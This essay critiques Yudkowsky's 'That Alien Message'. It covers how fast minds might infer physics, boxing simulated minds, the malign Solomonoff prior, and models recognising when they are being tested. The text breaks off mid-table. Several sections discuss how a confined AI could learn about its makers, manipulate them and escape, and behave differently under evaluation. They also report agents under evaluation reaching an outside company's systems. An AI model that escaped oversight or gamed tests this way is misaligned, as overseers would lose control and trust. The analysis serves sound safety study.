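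A webcam is unlikely to record anything like this by accident. Cavendish compared the same arm in the same closed room with the weights in two positions, so little else could explain the difference. Heavy objects move near light ones in ordinary footage too, but whoever moves them also brings warmth, draughts and vibration. Averaging over more footage would not remove these effects, just as it would not remove the effect of the breeze around titotal's apples.

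Newton made an impressive guess at the Earth's density more than a century before Cavendish measured it, but he couldn't have known how good it was. He estimated from the density of rocks that the Earth is five or six times as dense as water, and Cavendish's experiment gave about five and a half. Defenders of these stories could cite Newton's guess, and one defender of Yudkowsky's story has even claimed that physicists needed experiments mainly to reach a consensus. But Newton's reasoning would have looked just as sensible if the true figure had been four.

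People who decode unfamiliar computer files use Cavendish's method. They change one setting in the program that writes the file, save again and see which bytes differ. This can answer questions that no number of similar files would. Each experiment takes a fraction of a second, so Kelly's problem would hardly apply to a fast mind that studied software.

### How much faster could science go?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tries to put numbers on the problem in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI can analyse data and direct laboratory equipment and human assistants. Amodei asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be, meaning how much each further gain in intelligence would help. An air force that has run out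 of planes gains little from more pilots, and science may likewise be limited by something other than intelligence.

He lists five possible obstacles. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are too complicated or chaotic to predict. Laws and human habits slow things down. And nobody can get around physical limits such as the speed of light.

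He guesses that such AIs could make the important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. Both would mean at least 100 years of progress per calendar year, but he doubts the second because he believes some delay is unavoidable. A discovery that needs three six-month experiments in a row takes at least 18 months, though a thousand laboratories could make a thousand such discoveries in that time.

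Amodei's evidence that a shortage of intelligence holds biology back comes mainly from the history of its tools. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also notes that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.

CRISPR is a weaker example than he suggests. Nobody knew what it did for most of those 25 years, and it took experiments on yoghurt-making bacteria, published in 2007, to show that it protects bacteria against viruses. A cleverer reader of the early papers might have guessed this sooner, but would still have had to test the guess. Researchers who make several discoveries may also have better equipment and more money than their colleagues.

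Vaccines are a good example of the delay. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that people can now design an mRNA vaccine in two days. According to Amodei, approval of the COVID vaccines took nine months. A fast mind that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, but most of this saving would come from changes to trials and regulation.

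In a discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubted that anyone could be confident these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. Amodei expects AI to get around many of them eventually, for example by replacing some animal experiments with work on cells, or by building better instruments. He and the reader disagree mostly about how long this would take. The length of the delays matters more than their existence, as with the fixed part of each doubling in the speed-up arithmetic.

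### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Chaotic systems pose a different obstacle, because a mind can know their laws exactly and still be unable to predict them. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a simple example for the research group AI Impacts. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces between the disks without friction, and the player wants to predict its path.

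Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance x apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, where the direction of its surface differs by an angle of at least x/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now differ by at least twice that angle, 2x/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

L × 2x/R = 5x

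apart. The same thing happens at every bounce, so after N bounces the distance is at least 5ᴺ times the original one.

Suppose the player knows the ball's starting position to within 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces the error has grown to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so the ball could hit the middle of the next disk or miss it. Each fivefold improvement in measurement makes only one more bounce predictable. A starting error of 1 mm exceeds the radius after 2 bounces, and an error of a thousandth of a millimetre does so after 7.

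Heninger argues that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics sets a theoretical limit of 12 bounces. This is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow someone to fix its starting position roughly ten million times more precisely than 12 bounces require, which would add about ten bounces. But the surfaces of the ball and disks consist of jostling atoms, so 12 is a reasonable estimate of what any real player could manage. Thinking faster would not help in either case, because calculating the ball's path takes only school geometry.

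Heninger concludes in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that chaos limits how skilled a player can be. Readers who discussed it on LessWrong accepted his calculation but rejected this conclusion. Professional players score well by keeping to a part of the game that they can predict. Heninger himself explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them and avoid the chaotic part of the table. One reader claimed that they can go for days without losing a ball.

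Another reply was that a player who can keep correcting the ball doesn't need long predictions. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and nudge it before every bounce. The error grows to about half a millimetre between corrections, so the ball stays close to its intended path. Engineers similarly use fast-acting magnets to hold the hot, unstable gas inside an experimental fusion reactor. The reader pointed out that fast control, good prediction and powerful tools can partly replace one another. This is a real advantage for a fast mind, provided its tools are fast enough to act on its decisions.

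The readers are right about control, and Heninger's limit applies mainly to a mind that launches the ball and then can only watch. But people can't always choose a more predictable problem. For example, a doctor may want to know how a particular patient's tumour will develop.

### Fewer experiments, better chosen

Defenders of the stories can accept that experiments are necessary and argue that a very good reasoner would need far fewer of them. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 genes makes a cell resistant to a drug, and it takes a week to switch genes off and see whether the resistance disappears. Testing the genes one at a time may take 19 years, while switching off half of the remaining candidates each week takes ten weeks.

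An even better plan needs only ten dishes of cells and one week. The researcher gives each gene a ten-digit binary number. In the first dish, she switches off every gene whose first digit is 1, in the second dish every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give her the ten digits of the gene she wants. The plan assumes that the cells survive with half of these genes switched off and that the genes don't affect one another, which real genes often do. But if the assumptions hold, good design saves almost all of the 19 years. It can't shorten the last week, because the cells need that long to respond.

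A reasoner might also learn more from experiments that others have already done. One participant in the pinball discussion thought this would soon reach a limit. In his example, a machine that reads every published study of a medical risk can narrow a vague estimate somewhat, but then has to measure something itself. His opponent replied that nobody knows where such limits lie, since a robot with a fast enough camera can predict a coin toss that is random to most people. The reply is fair, but the robot succeeds because it has a better instrument.

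The humans in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* depend on the aliens' experiments, learning from their physics papers and using their laboratories. They suppose that even a species of rather dim scientists could collect enough data, given tens of thousands of years. Kelly's complaint that thinking cannot replace data is therefore not a good objection to the story, because the aliens have already done the slow experimental work.

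The better objection is that everything the humans order works the first time. Their molecules assemble into a first machine, which builds a second, which builds a third, and Yudkowsky mentions no failures. Amodei similarly doubts that anyone could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time. After each failed batch, the humans would have to wait for another delivery on the makers' clock, and three days leaves little time for that.

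The third part of the defenders' case is that the humans avoid failures by simulating their designs beforehand. A simulation can replace an experiment when scientists know the laws exactly and have enough computing power, but often they don't have enough. Physicists have known the laws that govern molecules since the 1920s, but the computation needed to solve the equations exactly grows so steeply with the number of electrons that chemists use approximations for all but small molecules. They have to check these approximations against measurements, as Kelly says, though they may not need to check every case.

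### Protein folding

Kelly's scenario and Yudkowsky's story both mention protein folding, and a real machine has since made a lot of progress on it. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment often takes months or years.

In 2020 DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) presented the second version of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. A blind contest tested it on proteins whose shapes experimenters had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error for the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. Amodei points out that it did much better than decades of careful physical modelling. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more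 than 200 million proteins.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had solved and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. Biologists had read these sequences from living things, so AlphaFold drew on a second large body of measurements.

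This is good evidence for the defenders' claim about published data. DeepMind predicted more than a thousand structures for every one that experimenters had supplied, and each prediction takes minutes or hours. But it also supports Kelly, because the scenario he quotes has an AI solve the problem in a few hours but doesn't mention the half-century of laboratory work that the solution relied on.

A better learner might have needed fewer protein structures. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt the system as OpenFold and found that about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training set, were enough to reach most of its accuracy. No experiment has shown how far the number could fall. A protein's shape also doesn't reveal everything that a designer of drugs or nanomachines would want to know. Even if a drug fits its target perfectly, researchers have to test it to find out whether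 it poisons the patient.

### Proofs and enzymes

Mathematics shows what AI can do when no experiment is needed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Next Web, in "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which matter in the study of prime numbers. They also include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but the proof did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure.

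The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of their importance, and OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. But this checking also consists of thinking, and a computer can do much of it quickly, without anyone having to wait for cells to grow as in a biology experiment.

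Laboratory science has produced a less clear example. On 23 September, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions), as Reuters reported in "Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system". *The New York Times* then asked, in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?", how much of the discovery was Claude's. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

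If the group is right, the case resembles AlphaFold on a small scale, with a machine drawing conclusions from measurements that people had spent years collecting. Claude may still have noticed something the group had missed. The dispute is about who deserves the credit, and finding out how much Claude inferred would require a record of what it was told and when. With a proof, people can check whether the result is true without such a record.

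### Laboratories without people

If experiments are the bottleneck, automating them could help, but automated laboratories can also produce mistakes quickly. In 2023, researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the automated analysis had misidentified about two-thirds of the claimed successes, which were probably known compounds.

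Newer laboratories collect more data from each experiment. In July 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that makes tiny crystals in a flowing liquid. Earlier systems of this kind waited for the reaction to finish and measured the product once. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a measurement as often as every half-second. This gives at least ten times as much data in the same period, but the chemical reaction takes as long as before.

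Robots can also get worse results than people. In December 2025 OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes to a standard method of copying DNA in bacteria, and that the best combination of changes made the method 79 times as efficient. When a robot carried out part of the procedure, it produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did by hand.

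In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design experiments for a largely automated laboratory, to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. It ran only six rounds of tests, because GPT-5 needed the results of each round to plan the next. More robots would have allowed more mixtures per round, and a faster model would have planned each round sooner, but neither would have made the proteins form faster.

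## Could simulated minds work out and influence their makers?

Yudkowsky's humans can use their makers' laboratories only because they first talked the makers into connecting them to a network. To get that far, they have to learn that their world is a simulation, what physics is like outside it, what the makers are like and how to influence them. Stars that flicker on schedule across a whole galaxy suggest that somebody controls the world from outside, and the grids show how objects move outside the simulation. The humans learn about the makers' minds mostly by talking to them. If the makers had left the stars alone and sent no pictures, the humans would have had much less evidence to work with.

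### Looking for a simulation from inside

Physicists have proposed tests of whether we live in a simulation that need no message from its makers. Nuclear physicists calculate how quarks behave by replacing continuous space with a grid of points, because a computer can't store values for infinitely many places. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage, who work in that field, supposed that our makers use a cubic grid too.

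On a grid with steps of length b, the shortest possible wave is two steps long. This limits the energy of a very fast particle moving along one of the grid's axes to roughly

E = πħc / b

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. Along the diagonals of the cubes, the limit on momentum is about 1.7 times higher. Cosmic rays reach energies of about 10²⁰ electronvolts, so the steps can be no longer than a few times 10⁻²⁷ m, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. If they are close to that length, the most energetic cosmic rays should favour some directions over others, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

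Nobody has found such a pattern, but this is weak evidence against a simulation, because the makers could use smaller steps, scatter the points irregularly or correct for the effect, as physicists already do to some extent in their own calculations. Finding the pattern would not prove that anyone had made the universe either, because space might have that structure naturally.

In *On Testing the Simulation Theory* (2017), Tom Campbell and colleagues assumed instead that the makers save computing power as video game designers do, by working out a result only when a player can see it. They proposed versions of the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass through two slits and build up a striped pattern unless something records which slit each one used. If their assumption is right, the stripes should return when the experimenters destroy the record before anybody looks at it, whereas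 ordinary quantum mechanics predicts that they won't.

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) calculated that simulating even a low-resolution Earth would take an astronomical amount of energy under our own laws of physics. He concluded that only a universe with very different properties could simulate ours. The makers in Yudkowsky's story live in such a universe.

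Even a mind that knows it is simulated may be unable to learn much about the physics outside. A program gives the same results on any computer that can run it, whether the computer has silicon chips or brass gears. The inhabitants of a faultless simulation could therefore infer little more than that the outer world allows computers with enough memory to hold their world. A fault such as a rounding error might also show how the machine stores numbers. Yudkowsky's humans don't need faults because the makers send them film.

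### AI models that recognise tests

Companies that test AI models face a practical version of this question, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given a random pair of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Both models and humans did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out a task with tools than on ordinary chat.

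Even with these figures, a model that suspects a test may still be wrong most of the time if tests are rare. For example, if it flags 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations, and one conversation in 100 is a test, only about 7% of its suspicions are correct. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 80 of the 100 tests and 990 of the 9,900 real ones.

Models also sometimes say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports that the model did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Every conversation in the audit was a test, so the figure does not measure how often the model would wrongly suspect a real user. The model may also have recognised other tests without saying so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the outside testing group Apollo Research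 saw so much of this behaviour in an early version that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

It would be much harder for a sealed mind to discover that its world is simulated than for an AI model to recognize that it is being tested. AI models have read a great deal about AI testing, and test writers often produce scenarios that would rarely occur in real life. The models can therefore compare a test with what they know of real use, whereas a sealed mind has never seen an unsimulated world.

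### What a picture says about whoever sent it

AI models have also learned a lot about human psychology from reading what their makers write. A mind that has only a film of a falling rock has much less evidence about its makers. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, the reader who doubted that the film would reveal its makers' psychology argued that many alien species could have sent the same one. If two kinds of maker are equally likely to send it, then by Bayes's rule, studying the film does not change the odds between them, however long the mind spends on it. The reader thought that clues about the makers' planet would not settle the matter either, unless evolution strongly favours one kind of mind.

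Another reader answered that the choice of film is also evidence. Suppose makers who want to teach the mind would begin with a falling rock one time in ten, while makers who only want to observe it would do so one time in a thousand. Receiving the film raises the odds in favour of teachers a hundredfold, regardless of what the rock looks like. This is a good reply, but it requires the mind to know how different makers would choose, and the mind has never met any. It might assume that they resemble itself. People who speculate about our own makers often make the same assumption, and *Dreams of AIXI* criticises them for picturing the simulators as future versions of ourselves when the range of possible minds is vast.

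The reader who made this reply also accepted that the mind would need more direct evidence, such as answers to its questions, before it could manipulate the makers. Conversation is a much better source than film because the mind can choose questions that distinguish between its remaining hypotheses. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers could pick out one kind of maker from a million. The humans in the story get about half an hour of conversation, which at normal speaking speed is some 4,500 words. That is far more than twenty bits, so the amount of data is probably not the main obstacle. But the mind still needs to have thought of the right kind of maker and to know what answers that kind would give.

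A long record of somebody's behaviour is not enough to work out what they want. A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and playing badly, or losing on purpose. Any behaviour fits any set of wants, given suitable assumptions about how well the person pursues them. AI researchers have proved that a general preference for simple explanations does not remove this ambiguity.

A mind that only wants to influence its makers needs to predict how they will respond to what it does, and it can sometimes do this without knowing why. This works best for reactions it has seen many times. But the makers may never have faced the decision it cares about most, which is whether to give it access to the outside.

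### A simulation that leaks nothing

If conversation reveals so much, the makers could refuse to talk to the minds. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this idea in a 2009 talk. A blogger's account, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (in the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave a simulation), give it no outside input, and go slowly. The makers could watch the minds, but the minds must not be able to see how the makers reacted.

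In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. As soon as the makers look at it, they receive information that affects them. The more useful the simulation is, the more it affects them. If a simulated scientist designs a drug and the makers produce it, she has changed their world, whether or not she knows they exist. Chalmers added that the makers could presumably give the minds greater access to the real world, and that many of the benefits of advanced AI might depend on that access.

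He therefore wanted to stop information from getting in as well as out. A mind that knows nothing about its makers still affects them, but it can't easily tailor its actions to influence them. Keeping information out would mean not talking to the minds or giving them human texts, from which a very intelligent mind could learn human psychology. Some information gets in anyway, because the makers design the simulated world and may leave traces of their habits in it. Chalmers imagined an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would search the world's flaws for evidence of its creators' weaknesses.

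One of Chalmers's own suggestions would leave a large clue of this kind. To save computing power, the makers could run the minds separately from the physics of their world, as video games do with their characters. Inhabitants who looked inside their own heads would presumably find no brain doing their thinking. Chalmers expects they would come to believe that the mind is separate from matter. They would be right, and they might then ask who had set up their world that way.

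Keeping information from the minds also makes them less useful. A simulated scientist can't cure a human disease without learning about human bodies. Mathematics is the best exception, because the makers could take proofs from the simulation without telling the minds anything about the outside world.

Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly succeed, perhaps even if it could only guess that it had designers. His argument supports the weaker conclusion that a useful simulation always has some influence on its makers. If the makers read only a single yes-or-no answer, the minds can at most choose between two things the makers were already prepared to do. So the minds' influence depends on how much the makers read and what they are willing to do in response.

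Chalmers still thought the precautions worthwhile for early systems that were not yet far beyond human ability. The makers could also slow the simulation's clock while they studied it, to give themselves more time to think. The makers in Yudkowsky's story never try this. Chalmers thought switching the simulation off might be out of the question, because it would be a form of genocide if the minds were conscious.

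Real tests of AI are much less sealed than the worlds Chalmers had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation reached a real outside company's systems, according to OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026).

### Worlds whose inhabitants suspect nothing

Jacob Cannell suggested in 2010 that the makers could keep the minds from wanting to leave by giving them no reason to think an outside world existed. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, he proposed building AIs loosely modelled on the human brain and raising them as a community in a realistic virtual world. They would believe, rationally given their evidence, that they were human. The operators could pause or rewind the world and listen to the inhabitants' inner monologues. He expected this to become possible between about 2020 and 2030.

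In Cannell's default version, the world looks entirely natural and the makers never contact anyone in it. He also considered a religious version, in which the makers perform miracles and issue commandments, but he worried that the inhabitants would become obsessed with their god. To keep the inhabitants from thinking too much about simulated minds, the makers could change the world's science so that brains seemed more powerful than they are and computers seemed less powerful. Cannell saw that too many such changes would make the inhabitants less useful for research on brains and computers, so he suggested dividing the research between two worlds, one with slow computers and one with powerful brains.

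Cannell's readers were mostly unconvinced. One asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult in this way. Cannell answered that Yudkowsky's makers reveal themselves by sending a message, whereas in his own worlds information would go in only once, during construction. When another reader predicted that the AIs would persuade their creators to release them, Cannell replied that the AIs would first need to believe they had creators.

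A more technical objection was that the simulated world would have to be consistent. The inhabitants might suspect a designer if their history did not follow from simple laws, and no computer could run such laws forward from the beginning of a universe to the rise of a civilisation. The inhabitants might also find traces of any shortcuts the makers took. Cannell replied that the simulation could start only a few generations before the present and that the approximations could be too fine for the inhabitants' senses to detect.

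This would probably be enough to fool people going about their daily lives, but Cannell wanted the inhabitants to do research. The makers would have to supply consistent results for every microscope and telescope the inhabitants built. They would also have to forge the fossils, old starlight and radioactive rocks that a short simulated history had not produced. If the makers could read every mind, they might notice early when a scientist was growing suspicious, though monitoring would become harder as the inhabitants sped up. Cannell acknowledged that fast, superintelligent inhabitants would be more likely to find flaws, and said that the makers would not need to keep up the pretence forever.

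His best argument is that we probably live in a simulation ourselves, but our universe doesn't contain enough information for us to discover much about what lies outside it. People have not discovered anything of the kind. If we are in a simulation, this shows that inhabitants can remain ignorant, but nobody knows whether we are.

One reader also pointed out that Cannell was proposing to confine a whole civilisation to a simulation for economic gain. Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the moral implications and called them complex.

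### Minds inside a method of prediction

Solomonoff induction would create simulated minds without anybody intending it, because some of the programs it considers contain thinking beings. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some of these beings would have a motive to influence whoever used the method's predictions, and a way to do it. The argument has five steps:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes with simple laws. The method gives them a high weight however long they take to run.
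2. In some of these universes, beings with aims of their own evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. The beings realise that anyone using Solomonoff induction would give their universe a high weight. To make predictions from it, a program also needs a rule for reading bits out of it, such as "report the state of this cell every million steps". The beings take control of the places that the simplest rules would read.
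4. They work out where people in other universes rely on Solomonoff induction for important decisions. They simulate those people and make the chosen places display correct predictions of the data the people will see, so the programs that read these places keep their weight.
5. At a decisive moment, they display a false prediction that leads somebody to do what they want.

These beings have no camera and receive no messages, so they have to infer everything about their makers by reasoning about which universes are likely. This is the most extreme version of the inference claim. Solomonoff's theorem does not rule it out, because the beings may need only one well-timed error and the theorem does not limit when errors occur.

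### Would the beings' programs be short enough?

The beings can succeed only if their programs have enough weight compared with programs that simply describe our world and the camera in it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates the length of the beings' program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. In a suitable programming language, the rule takes about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life perhaps 8, and the instructions for reading the output no more than 2. The post rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a likely range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

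In return, the beings save some of the bits that an honest program needs to locate the camera. They can ignore the insides of stars and empty space, and focus on people who use a version of the method in which the beings' universe is simple. By the post's guess, this makes their predictions a million to a billion times more concentrated, and ignoring unimportant decisions adds another factor of a thousand. Together, these save 30 to 40 bits.

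By these figures the beings lose easily, because specifying their own universe takes 128 bits and they save at most 40. Christiano, however, thought that such beings might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight of all programs that do anything interesting. Their disadvantage would then be at most 20 to 30 bits, and they would probably win. The post also suggests that the observations surrounding an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, far more than the 16 bytes (128 bits) needed to specify the beings' universe. But the beings' predictions have to match those observations too, so the megabyte helps them only if they can describe it more briefly than a program without such beings can. Nobody has calculated whether they could.

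Critics have raised several other objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The simplest reading rules start at the beginning of a universe, before any beings exist to control the output. | Honest programs need complicated reading rules too, and a rule that starts at some very late time can be almost as short. |
| A program that predicts well and then turns harmful must be longer than one that only predicts well. | The change of behaviour is not written into the program. The beings decide on it themselves. |
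| Beings with different aims would cancel one another out. | One very simple universe might outweigh the rest, or a hundred universes could each act with a 1% chance. |
| Simulating other universes costs too much computing power. | Universes differ in how much they have, and one set of simulations could influence many decisions. |
| The beings cannot see the output, so they cannot know how to change it. | They don't need to control one particular program. They need only make the false prediction more likely across all the programs that contain them. |

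The last objection is stronger than the reply suggests. For every program that writes a 1 when it reads a certain cell, there is another that writes a 0. If the two are equally long, the beings can't shift the balance by controlling the cell. Defenders answer that a rule that copies a cell is usually slightly shorter than one that reverses it, but this gives the beings only a small advantage.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a further doubt about whether the beings could understand the method well enough to control its predictions while using less computing power than its users do, as the argument requires. One reader answered that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

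*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* explains why a former sceptic reconsidered. He had thought that if Solomonoff induction gave the beings significant probability, its users should too, so the method would not be making a mistake. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not start with the assumption that it is running on a computer inside the world it is predicting. Without that assumption, it is unexpected that the data comes from a robot's camera and not from somewhere like the middle of a star. A universe full of beings who care only about decision-makers would explain why it does.

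The post quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of our planet. Each takes about as many bits to locate as the real planet does, but together they have as much weight as a single program 40 bits shorter. The post's author replies that the programs must also specify when the simulators will interfere. Moments that take few bits to specify become rarer over time, so if no interference occurs, a predictor should eventually stop predicting it, though this could take many years. The simulators would also need to care a great deal about worlds they can never visit. He no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed, but guesses that the method "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

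His readers discussed whether a time limit would solve the problem. One prefers a version that limits the programs' length and running time, as Hutter's AIXItl does, and that has a similar bound on its errors. Another pointed out that the time limit would usually exclude both our own universe and universes full of scheming beings, because they take far too long to compute. But he thought the search might then settle on a faster program that predicted well and had aims of its own, and that the bound on errors would not stop it from waiting for the right moment to make a false prediction.

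## Are the people in the story a fair model of an AI?

The confined minds in *That Alien Message* are human, which makes them easier to picture than the beings that might scheme inside a Solomonoff predictor. Yudkowsky means the humans to stand for an AI and the tentacled aliens to stand for us. This was unclear to some readers, one of whom asked in the comments whether the people on Earth were collectively the AI. Another reader confirmed it.

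Yudkowsky explained the next day in *My Childhood Role Model* that he used humans because he expected readers to assume that a machine could not make sense of a picture. This worked for some readers. One who had read a lot of his writing on AI said he had never seen anything as convincing as this post and the one before it. Another already accepted that people could not safely keep an AI in a box, and said the story made the reasons clearer. A third missed the point until the last paragraphs and was "completely caught off guard". All three were already familiar with Yudkowsky's ideas, so their comments are little evidence of how the story affects people who start out sceptical. One reader called the analogy "a bit disingenuous", because the deductions seem believable only if the people making them already have a world of their own.

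### What the humans know beforehand

A commenter made this objection in 2008. He argued that humans can analyse the flickering stars because they have taken in a much richer stream of experience since birth. If somebody uploads Einstein to a very fast computer and shows him one frame every ten years, he wrote, "he’ll just go mad and die". A mind that had only ever received the frames would have nothing to reason with. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* makes a similar argument about the falling apple. It argues that minds have to build knowledge in sequence and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from somewhere else.

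Madness is a problem for human brains that a machine might not have. The rest of the objection is a good one against the machine with a webcam, and the story is much too favourable to that machine. One defender replied that a mind could in principle try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that best explained the film, but he admitted that nobody has enough computing power to do this.

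Another reader pointed out that an AI with even read-only access to the internet would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. This defends the analogy, but only by applying it to a different kind of AI. Such an AI would start out knowing a great deal about its makers, whereas the humans in the story know nothing about the aliens, so the story understates the AI's advantage.

### Computers, laboratories and a narrow channel

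A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Rational Animations posted Frost's script for the animated version, noticed another difference. The humans have an entire universe in which to build computers and run experiments, while an AI has only the hardware its makers give it. Until the AI had taken over part of the world, its makers would have more computing power than it did. This difference makes the story too favourable to the AI. The humans' computers matter more here than their laboratories, because they need enormous computing power to simulate alien proteins but can't learn about alien physics directly from experiments in their own universe.

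The story underestimates how much information an AI can take in at once. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can take in up to a million tokens at a time. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 32 million bits. At one flickering star a second, the humans would need about a year to receive that much.

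### A shared goal for half a billion years

Nobody could expect real people to stay united for half a billion years, but the story does not clearly overstate what an AI could do. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model, and identical copies may find it easier to agree than people do. The copies may also come to disagree as they work on different things, and nobody has tested whether a model would keep one goal for even a subjective century. An AI that already knew its makers would not need such a long plan.

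Readers also disagreed about what the humans would want. One thought they would be happy to cooperate with their simulators, and another thought most would worship them. Someone replied that people could not be safe for long while others controlled the machine running them. These are all guesses about human nature. An AI might not want freedom or survival for its own sake, but it might still remove people who stood in the way of some other goal, however pointless it seemed to us.

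Yudkowsky himself rejected part of the analogy in the comments on *That Alien Message*. A reader asked how moral it would be to make all those human minds think and act exactly as the aliens wished. "Immoral, of course," he replied, and said that a friendly AI should not be a person. He thought designing a new person well would be even harder than making an AI safe, and that nobody should create a person merely as a means to something else. He also thought a very powerful person with its own rights would leave existing humans with less say over the future, and that a team of programmers should not make that decision for everyone.

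The humans may therefore be a model of an AI's abilities, but they are a poor model of the AI he wanted people to build. Casting people in the role makes escape look justified, since most readers will side with prisoners who fear that somebody may switch off their world. It doesn't make escape any easier or harder.

### Makers who are not watching

One sarcastic reader concluded that we should not build a mind as clever as billions of people, give it a vast world to develop in and then ignore it. "So, um, let's not then," he wrote. The reply was that one disastrous plan does not make every other plan safe. This is correct, but it does not show how risky the more careful plans are.

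The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the aliens were unrealistically inexperienced. They seem never to have dealt with a simulated civilisation before, whereas any powerful AI will come after many weaker ones, some of which will probably have caused trouble. In his version, the aliens open with a threat. They say the last people they contacted interfered with their internet and got a lot of aliens killed, so now they are watching every move.

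AI companies also have better ways to monitor their models than the aliens use on their humans. They can read much of a model's written reasoning and run the same test many times, although models sometimes recognise the tests. In these ways the story makes things too easy for the AI. But the aliens keep their humans off the network until the humans persuade them to allow access. Companies now sell models that can search the web and use other software from the day of release, without having to persuade anyone to connect them.

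### How fast do present models think?

Speed is easier to measure. The closest thing to a thinking speed that outsiders can observe is the rate at which a model writes. *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, a page by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives the rate for OpenAI's flagship model in its strongest setting. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives one for the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest model, and MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranks faster ones as of June. Adults read about 240 words a minute and type about 40, which gives these rough multiples:

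| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of reading speed | Multiple of typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
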